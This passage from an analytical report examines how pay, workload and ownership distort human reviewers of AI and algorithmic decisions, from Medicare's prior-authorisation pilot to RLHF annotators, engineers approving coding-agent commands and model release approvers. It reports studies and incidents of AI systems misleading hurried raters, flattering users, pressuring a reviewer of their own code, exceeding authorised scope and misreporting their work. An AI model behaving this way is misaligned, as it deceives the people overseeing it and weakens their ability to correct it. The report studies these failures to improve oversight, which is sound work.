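| 90% | −$13 | −$179 |

Denying a stimulator is more profitable than approving it unless the chance of reversal is above 89%. For an injection, the threshold is about 5%. In Medicare Advantage, doctors and patients rarely challenge denials, and about 10% of all denials are reversed. If challenges were as rare here, the contractor would gain by wrongly denying stimulators but lose by wrongly denying injections. So the same rules can reward wrongful denials of expensive treatments while discouraging them for cheap ones.

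The rule that a contractor receives no payment for an overturned denial removes the gain from a wrongful denial but adds no penalty, so it is a limited deterrent. If handling challenges and employing clinicians cost nothing, denying a request would be at least as profitable as approving it, even if 99% of denials were overturned.

CMS also makes only one payment per patient for each service, so a contractor cannot earn more by rejecting the same request repeatedly. CMS argues that this encourages accurate decisions, because doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and the contractor bears the cost. But a resubmitted request goes back to the company that rejected it, which keeps the $1,720 only if it rejects the stimulator again. The patient's doctor can ask to discuss the case with another clinician, which helps if that clinician is free to disagree with the first.

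Because a clinician must confirm each denial, denials cost the contractor slightly more than approvals, which matters for an injection but hardly at all for a stimulator. The requirement also means that the contractor gets paid only if a clinician agrees with the denial. CMS's formula determines what the contractor earns, but how far the clinician shares the contractor's financial interest in denials depends on the contractor's own arrangements for pay, workload and appraisal.

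The strongest safeguard is probably the quality adjustment, because it can reduce a contractor's pay for correct denials as well as wrong ones. CMS audits the contractors' decisions, scores them on accuracy and speed, and pays less to those that score badly. Suppose a contractor correctly denies 1,000 stimulators and wrongly denies 50 more, and 10% of the wrongful denials are overturned. The wrongful denials earn it about $74,000. It earns about $1.8 million from all the denials that stand, so a cut of just over 4% would cancel the gain.

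For this to work, CMS would have to notice that about 5% of the denials were wrong and respond with a large enough cut. Wrong denials are easiest to notice when they clearly break Medicare's rules. In a doubtful case, such as a patient whose records do not quite prove that other treatments have failed, an auditor may accept either decision, so the contractor could deny every doubtful case without lowering its score.

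CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a contractor from the pilot. A company that expects to earn money until 2031 has a lot to lose, although CMS might hesitate to remove the only company reviewing requests in a state.

### The pilot's first year

CMS found problems almost immediately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the agency for its records and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials of care and include reports of harm to patients. A second release, on 27 October, included letters, summarised by Hanson, that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors between January and March.

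| Contractor | What CMS complained about | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and technical problems that had not affected clinical review |
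| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working a month after it was due | None in the release |

Most of these complaints are about administration. A late letter can delay treatment, but it earns the contractor nothing and may lower its quality score, so it looks more like poor preparation than a conflict of interest. Only the letter to Virtix concerns the verdicts. Unusual patterns of denial could come from a badly adjusted AI, a misunderstanding of Medicare's rules or a preference for profitable verdicts.

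Delays have affected patients. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. He arrived for one in February and learned that he now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later. Hanson cites an April survey in which 16 Washington state hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

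Hanson's account of the letters doesn't include denial rates, the obvious place to start. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS in June to ask for more data. But even a high denial rate would be ambiguous, because CMS chose these services on the grounds that doctors often provide them unnecessarily. If 40% of requests failed to meet Medicare's rules, an honest reviewer would deny 40% of them.

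The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the pilot's legal basis and concluded in May 2026 that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the contractors. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the pilot took effect. These findings confirm that the contractors have real power over patients' care, but do not cover how well they use it.

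The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which the medical journal JAMA published in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports the unadjusted changes for the first six months.

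| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

The last row covers the services that CMS left out. If doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back for an unrelated reason, use of these services should have fallen as sharply as use of the others, but the difference there was small and not statistically significant. Prior authorisation therefore probably caused most of the fall in the other services. The effect on Medicare patients may be larger than the table suggests, because the records also cover people with other insurance.

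But treatment can fall without any wrongful denials. Some doctors may have stopped requesting procedures they knew were hard to justify, and some patients may have been waiting for a decision. The effect weakened between the first and second quarters, which would make sense if some procedures were only delayed. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. The fall also doesn't measure the contractors' profits, since a contractor earns nothing when a doctor decides not to request a procedure.

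Members of Congress have tried several times to stop the pilot. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have barred federal spending on it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. In early December, the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Opponents could try to end the pilot in the next spending bill.

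### Evidence that would reveal distorted judgement

CMS could check whether the contractors' clinicians deny too much by giving a random sample of their cases to doctors who do not know the original verdict and do not work for a contractor. The sample would need to include both approvals and denials. If the clinicians wrongly denied 8% of valid requests and wrongly approved 8% of invalid ones, they might just be making mistakes. Rates of 15% and 1% would mean they were favouring denials, which profit their employer.

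Such a pattern would not prove that money was the cause. A clinician might sincerely believe that most of these procedures are useless, and CMS itself suspects that many are. The companies that normally process Medicare claims offer a comparison, because they can review the same kinds of request but don't earn more by denying them. If their clinicians denied just as many valid requests, the cause would probably be Medicare's criteria or a common medical opinion.

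The payment formula allows another test. CMS calculates a separate benchmark for each service, region and period, so the reward for a denial can change while the medical criteria stay the same. Suppose the benchmark for stimulators rises by a third in one state and stays level in another. If the contractor in the first state then begins to deny more requests from patients with similar medical records, its financial interest is the most likely explanation, though CMS would have to rule out that doctors there had begun to send weaker requests.

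CMS would also need to know whether the clinicians or the software had changed. A contractor could adjust its AI to recommend more denials while its clinicians went on confirming 95% of them. CMS could tell the difference only if it had the AI's original recommendation for each request, the clinician's decision and the time she spent on the file. To trace the effect to her employer, it would also need records of how the contractor sets her workload, pay and targets. UnitedHealth resisted giving this kind of information to the court in Minnesota.

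## Reviewers in AI development: annotators, engineers and release approvers

Annotators rate a model's answers during training, and many must work fast to earn a reasonable wage. Engineers approve the code that AI agents write and the commands the agents ask to run, but they also want to finish their own projects. Release approvers decide when a new model is ready to sell, although a launch would benefit their employer and often increase the value of shares they own.

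An annotator's mistake can affect more people than most other reviewers' mistakes, because preferring a wrong answer helps train a model that may give similar answers to millions of people. A claims doctor who signs a wrong denial, by comparison, harms one patient.

### How ratings become a training signal

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides into three stages. First, the developer trains a model to imitate good examples. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, while limiting how much it changes.

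The reward model learns scores that fit the annotators' choices under this formula:

chance that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If annotators choose each answer half the time, the scores are equal. If they choose A 80% of the time, its score is about 1.4 higher.

Suppose response A is correct but plain, and response B is wrong but confident. Annotators who check the facts choose A 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if 60% of the ratings come from annotators who don't check.

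| What the other 60% do | Ratings that favour A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Check like everyone else | 80% | +1.4 |
| Choose at random | 62% | +0.5 |
| Choose the confident answer 90% of the time | 38% | −0.5 |

Random choices by annotators weaken the training signal, but it still favours the correct answer. A shortcut that annotators share reverses the signal, so the final stage of training would teach the model to give confident wrong answers. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not help, because the new annotators would take the same shortcut.

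Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly argue that stress could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis and note that there is less public evidence about the strain of rating answers than about the strain of moderating content.

### How pay and time limits affect ratings

The most detailed recent evidence on working conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents, who included search raters, moderators and people who train chatbots, earned a median wage of $15 an hour.

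Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the contractor Telus gave the example of having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long. Someone on $15 an hour who took ten minutes would be paid for only five, which would halve their real wage to $7.50 an hour.

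A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described tasks that expired at the time limit and then paid nothing. An annotator who is still unsure after 55 minutes of a one-hour task therefore has a strong reason to submit whatever answer she has.

The survey probably over-represents unhappy workers because its organisers recruited through social media and worker networks. It also records what workers thought of the time limits, not how many ratings they got wrong.

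Some annotators earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate. An hourly wage with no time limit removes the reason to rush. But a lawyer earning $400 an hour has more to lose if she is dropped from a project, so she may be more careful to give the ratings her employer expects.

Employers communicate those expectations partly through agreement scores. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers must decide whether to check ratings against those of other annotators or the developers' own "gold label" answers, and whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. Practice varies, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of AI developers' methods, quotes a 2022 paper reporting that workers were not filtered by agreement.

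*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used graduates hired at $35 an hour to grade documents, and a separate team could exclude anyone whose agreement with the others was low. The team excluded one person, for reasons the paper does not specify. Restoring that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%, but this comparison cannot show whether the threat of exclusion made the other 46 annotators grade more conventionally.

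An agreement score is especially doubtful when people can reasonably prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checks by experts work poorly for preference ratings, partly because annotators differ from one another. The expert may also know less than the annotator. The former Outlier worker, a business specialist, complained of being marked down by a non-specialist. Managers did not deal properly with appeals and instead advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks well.

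Annotators can also save time by having an AI do the rating, a kind of rubber-stamping in which the developer doesn't get the human judgement it paid for. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools in work meant to train OpenAI's models.

Inconsistent ratings can change the training data substantially. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The study does not show that pay or time limits caused the inconsistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often either have no settled opinion to report or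 interpret the same question differently.

### Whether models learn to satisfy hurried raters

If raters accept answers that merely look right, a model might learn to produce them. In the best-known test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words), more than most people can read in that time. After RLHF, the model was hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. In a similar experiment with programming, the model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use.

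In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the stories. The original model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

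When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other versions, so their result does not rule out the effect. But the original figures do not reliably indicate its size in ordinary training.

Even if the original result were sound, it would be evidence about time pressure rather than a conflict of interest. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgement about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one, so the evaluators had a reason to be accurate but may not have had enough time.

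Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model on human approval rewards it for misleading people. They say this has already happened in products that learned from users' feedback, which companies collect differently from annotators' ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) add theoretical support by analysing what happens when annotators favour answers that agree with the user. If such answers receive a higher average reward, training makes the model agree with users more often, even when they are wrong. Hurried annotators might favour agreeable answers more than careful ones do, because recognising agreement takes no research. This is an inference from annotators' incentives, and the analysis did not test it.

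### Engineers who review AI-written code

The AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic, in September 2026, according to the company's October stock market filing, which Ducellier (2026) discusses in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. The figure indicates how much AI-written code there is to check, but it doesn't measure how carefully engineers check it.

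More output can leave less time for each review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let its coding agent work with fewer interruptions complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. If their colleagues spend the same total time on reviews, each change gets about 20% less time. But nobody measured the reviews, and the people who adopted this mode may already have been more productive.

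In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report what managers and reviewers told an industry panel in New Zealand. The person who created a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer about 20%, but AI has reversed those shares. Someone can now generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour and send it to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. Managers expect work that used to take days or weeks to be done in hours. One manager wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go".

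These are anecdotes, and an overloaded reviewer has a conflict of interest only if her employer also judges her by how quickly the work goes out. A reviewer may also be the person who asked for the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that someone using an AI agent must pursue her own goal while also judging whether the agent's actions are safe. An engineer who wants to finish for the day has a reason to believe the agent's report that the program works.

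Mitchell and colleagues emphasize attention and skill more than self-interest. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save effort, but they could also come from automation bias or a lack of practice.

### Agents that ask for permission

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command, such as one that deletes a folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, the company said users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. By August, the company put the figure at 97%.

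A high approval rate, like the high override rates for clinical alerts, does not prove carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. But a reviewer may also have little personal reason to look. If an engineer needs 15 seconds to read each request properly, she will spend over four hours reading for every dangerous command she finds. This is worthwhile for her if the command would have destroyed a day of her work. But if it would have set her back an hour and her company's customers a week, the reading saves the customers far more time than it takes, while she loses more time than she saves.

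The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may have more to gain from reading a plan than a routine command, because a bad plan wastes their own time, and they have fewer plans to read. Plans are also more likely to be wrong in some way, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how much the users' interests matter.

In a more direct test of reviewers, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Anthropic compared them with its "auto mode", in which another AI system checks each command.

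| Who checked | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Auto mode | 89% |

Anthropic's results are direct evidence that people approve dangerous commands, but not that a conflict of interest is the cause. Testers caught fewer of these commands as a session went on, which looks more like fatigue or habit, since they presumably had as much at stake at the end as at the beginning. Even early on, they missed more than four in five. They were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to worry than engineers who might damage their own code. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

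Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their mode, and they may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but personally checks the reviews that Claude Code writes of other people's changes. This is not what we would expect if his only interest were in his own code. He may be considerate, or he may care about his professional standing, since a careless review would reach colleagues under his name. Either motive would make him more careful with work that affects others.

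AI agents may influence the review of their own work. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressured the maintainer who was reviewing its change to a software project.

Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, which arises when a developer uses engineers' approvals in training, as it would annotators' ratings. If each approval counts as a success, a tired engineer who approves whatever is easy to read will reward the agent for confident, oversimplified summaries. Those summaries will then make the next review easier to skip. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and have not measured it in a working product.

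### Approving a model for release

Release approvers have more time and authority than annotators, and usually more money at stake. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. In a market growing that fast, delaying a release can be expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company as arguing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

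Approvers who own shares in the company have some of this interest themselves. Suppose that releasing a model would raise the value of an approver's shares by 3%, but that a serious accident would halve it. On average, she gains from a release if the chance of an accident is below about 6%. If an accident would also do 20 times as much harm to other people as to shareholders, and the rise in the share price is the only benefit, the release is worth the risk only if the chance is below about 0.3%. Her shares therefore give her a reason to avoid serious accidents, but one far too weak to reflect the harm to other people.

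Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is intended to take a broader view, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Rijo reports that the seven founders will keep 50.1% of the vote after the company goes public. Both companies have begun to admit outside assessors, but their own leaders still decide what to release.

None of this proves that anyone has approved an unsafe model for money, and in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor both in tests of whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorised and in tests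 of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its approval process can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that the process is free of distortion, because the cancellation may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A refusal would be stronger evidence of the approvers' independence if the danger fell mainly on people who were not customers.

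The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

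People who give up well-paid jobs to make such criticisms probably believe them, but they may still be wrong. They complain in general terms and do not identify a release that an approver with nothing to gain would have stopped. The resignations are also consistent with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company can stop one clearly worse model and still be too lenient with doubtful ones.

The resignations may also change who approves future releases. On 8 October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. If many do, the remaining approvers will tend to be less worried about safety. A similar selection occurs when an insurer keeps only the doctors who agree with its software.

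The idea that owning shares affects approvers' release decisions is an inference from their incentives. To measure any effect, researchers would need test results for many models, including borderline ones, along with each approver's recommendation and shareholdings. They could then see whether approvers with more to gain were more willing to approve the same model.

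## Paying, testing and timing reviewers

An organisation can keep the same reviewers and still change what they gain by checking. It can pay them differently, test them with planted errors, or change the order and timing of their work. Reviewers can game all of these methods, usually by meeting the employer's measures of checking without actually checking the outputs.

### Bonuses for working without the AI

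A bonus for correct decisions pays the same whether the reviewer worked out the answer or copied it from the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why this favours copying. In their model, the AI has a chance A of being right, and a person working alone has a chance H but bears an effort cost e. If a right answer earns her w more than a wrong one, she follows the AI whenever

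A ≥ H − e / w

Suppose a reviewer earns 6p for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and avoiding the effort of working alone is worth 1p to her. Then e / w is about 17 percentage points, so if she would be right 80% of the time alone, she will follow an AI that is right only 64% of the time. She will do this even if she knows exactly how accurate the AI is, because the extra 16 points of accuracy would earn her an average of 0.96p per answer, less than the 1p that avoiding the effort is worth to her.

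Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus that the reviewer earns only if she works alone and gets the answer right. In their model, a bonus of e / H, which is 1.25p in this example, makes her follow the AI only when it is at least as accurate as she is. A larger bonus leads her to work alone even when the AI is more accurate.

They tested two such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then accepted the answer or solved the picture themselves. Each pay plan had 60 participants and the same maximum payout of £1.80.

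| | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it alone | None | 3p on every picture | 6p if the AI's confidence was below 50% |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
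| Pictures finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI. People on the targeted plan accepted its answer for 10% of the pictures with a bonus and 45% of those without one, so they were responding to whether each picture carried a bonus.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy overall, but the gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. A difference that small between two groups of 60 people would normally be well within chance (p of about 0.6). The paper's analysis gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, and it appears to have counted those weights as extra participants. Even the seven-point gain on the pictures where people tend to beat the AI would not be significant in an ordinary test.

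The bonus was also easy to game. A participant could choose to solve a picture and then enter the answer the AI had just shown her. On the fixed plan, this doubled her pay for a right answer. People on that plan chose to solve the picture and gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 32% on the targeted plan and 17% on ordinary pay. Some of these cases must have been honest agreement, but participants also described entering the AI's answer for the money.

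Targeting the bonus reduces this waste, but the employer has to know when the AI is unreliable. If the AI is confidently wrong, the plan offers no bonus, and the reviewer has the least reason to look for an error that only she could catch.

### Why another bonus made no difference

A much larger experiment found that a bonus had no meaningful effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had written the figures and put errors in some. Half of the participants could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 fee if their accuracy was in the top 10%. Those offered the bonus were no more accurate than the others, and hardly more willing to correct the AI. The Harvard Data Science Review published the study in April 2026.

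In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported a similar result. Their participants checked facts in AI-written sentences. A bonus for accuracy brought no significant improvement and did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's help.

These findings conflict less than they seem, because Holstein and colleagues mainly changed how often people followed the AI and had little effect on how often they were right. The bonuses also rewarded different things. A typical participant in the emissions study had a 10% chance of winning 75p, worth less than a penny per table on average, and could not know how much trying harder would improve that chance. In the picture study, one visible action could earn up to 6p.

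Lack of effort may not have been the main problem in the emissions study. Participants already spent nearly a minute on each table. They corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules participants had been shown. A bonus cannot do much for someone who has looked at the table and misunderstood the rule. It is more likely to help when reviewers could find errors but choose not to look, as with the Indian loan officers who read more of each file when their pay depended on repayment.

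To test this explanation, a researcher would have to vary the size of the bonus and what it rewards within the same task.

### Making both verdicts equally easy

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half the participants could mark it as wrong with a click, which was no more work than approving it. The others also had to type the correct value. This second group let more errors through but also changed fewer figures that had been right.

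The group that had to type was right slightly more often (68% versus 66%), although the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Having to type made people less willing to object, as anything that makes overriding harder should, but it did not make their judgments worse overall. This reluctance is harmful if missed errors do more damage than mistaken overrides, which is usually why an organisation has reviewers.

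An employer can equalise the effort of approving and rejecting outputs by making approval harder or rejection easier. Suppose a reviewer overrides 50 of every 1,000 outputs and spends a minute explaining each override. Requiring explanations for the 950 approvals too would add almost 16 hours of work. Beck and colleagues suggest instead that one group should judge the outputs and another should correct the ones the first group flags. Someone else then writes the 50 explanations, and the reviewer can approve or reject with one click.

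Both solutions have weaknesses. A reviewer who must explain every approval can paste in the same sentence each time. A reviewer who can reject with one click may flag any file that looks difficult and leave her colleague to read it. The employer could discourage this by tracking how many of her flags are justified, but that would be an agreement score and would have the same problems that such scores cause for content moderators.

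### Planted test cases

A planted test case is an item with a known right answer, which the organisation mixes into the queue unannounced. To test a claims doctor, an insurer could take a claim that independent specialists agree it should pay, attach a recommendation to deny, and see whether she overrides the recommendation. The software then has to cancel her verdict so that it affects no real patient. The insurer must also plant some correct denials, because a doctor who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

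Planted errors give the reviewer a reason to check even if the AI rarely fails. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, the penalty for a missed error had to rise from 500 to 625 before checking was worthwhile for her, because the employer traced only a tenth of missed errors to her. Suppose planted errors now make up 1% of the queue and the employer notices every one she misses. A penalty of 26 for each missed planted error would then be enough, with the penalty for missing a real error left at 500. If the AI made no errors at all, a penalty of 125 for each missed planted error would be enough.

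It takes many planted errors to show that a reviewer is reliable. If she misses a share m of errors, her chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, after a perfect score:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table assumes that she reviews 200 items a day, two of which are planted errors.

| Planted errors, all caught | Her miss rate could still be | Working days needed |
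|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 10 |
| 59 | 5% | 30 |
| 299 | 1% | 150 |

Comparing individuals is harder still. If one reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors and another catches 15, two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. An employer who paid bonuses on such scores would mostly be rewarding luck. Pooling a team's results gives a much more precise estimate of its catch rate, but doesn't show which reviewer has stopped reading the outputs.

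Airports routinely use planted tests, and many countries require them. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the security officer whether they caught it. Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no feedback. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain officers who score below a minimum and let them return to screening only after they pass a test.

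*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined these tests at a European airport where officers caught 88% of the planted threats. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The officers found problems in 65% of the images where the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had added one to a bag.

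If officers recognise some tests as fakes, the score overstates how well they would detect a real threat. Suppose, for illustration, that they always caught the 34% of images that looked wrong. A score of 88% overall would then mean they caught only 82% of the realistic images, and missed 18% of them rather than 12%. Riz à Porta and colleagues did not measure whether officers caught the odd-looking images more often. They think the tests still serve their purpose, since about two thirds of the images looked realistic. But an officer whose job depends on the score has a reason to learn what fakes look like, which would not help them find a real bomb.

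Reviewers' scores also depend on which errors the test uses. The people in the emissions study would appear to catch four errors in five if an employer tested them with wrong digits, but fewer than one in three if the employer used broken accounting rules.

Some errors are hard to notice because information is missing and nothing on the page is wrong. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Together they found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, but a test without omissions could not reveal it if they do. Litvak did not count false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

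An employer can also choose tests that produce the verdicts it wants. If an insurer planted only correct denials as test cases, its doctors would get perfect scores by approving every denial.

Regulators and researchers have begun to recommend planted tests for people who review AI. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" exercises as an option for making sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that their reviewers miss, and say that nobody has published a comparable test of the companies' human reviewers. The closest is Anthropic's test of recruited software testers, who blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

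Such a test may be slow where people review very little. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Twenty planted cases would take up 40% of a week's reading, so the company would probably have to spread them over months.

### Minimum review times

A minimum review time is meant to remove the reward for skipping a check. If a doctor reviewing claims must wait six minutes before submitting each verdict, she gains nothing by deciding in ten seconds, unless she can do something else while she waits. She may be able to answer emails or open several files at once. The rule also fails if she has a quota of 30 claims an hour, because she can meet that quota only by running several timers at the same time.

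The time a reviewer spends on a file is a poor measure of how well she checks it. In the emissions study, participants averaged 55 seconds both on figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the study found that slower participants did slightly better but also rejected more figures that were right. It did not set a minimum time, so it cannot show what effect one would have. The ICO's guidance recommends a manageable caseload, which at least gives reviewers time to check without imposing a minimum.

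### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An employer can also require the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. She then has to do some work before she has anything to copy, and the employer has a record of when she changed her mind. This should also reduce automation bias, because the AI's answer cannot influence her first impression.

A trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 found no benefit from having reviewers give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave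 their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it less accurate with each set of recordings. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third set and none of the last. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the last set, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, while those who saw its answer first were right 65% of the time.

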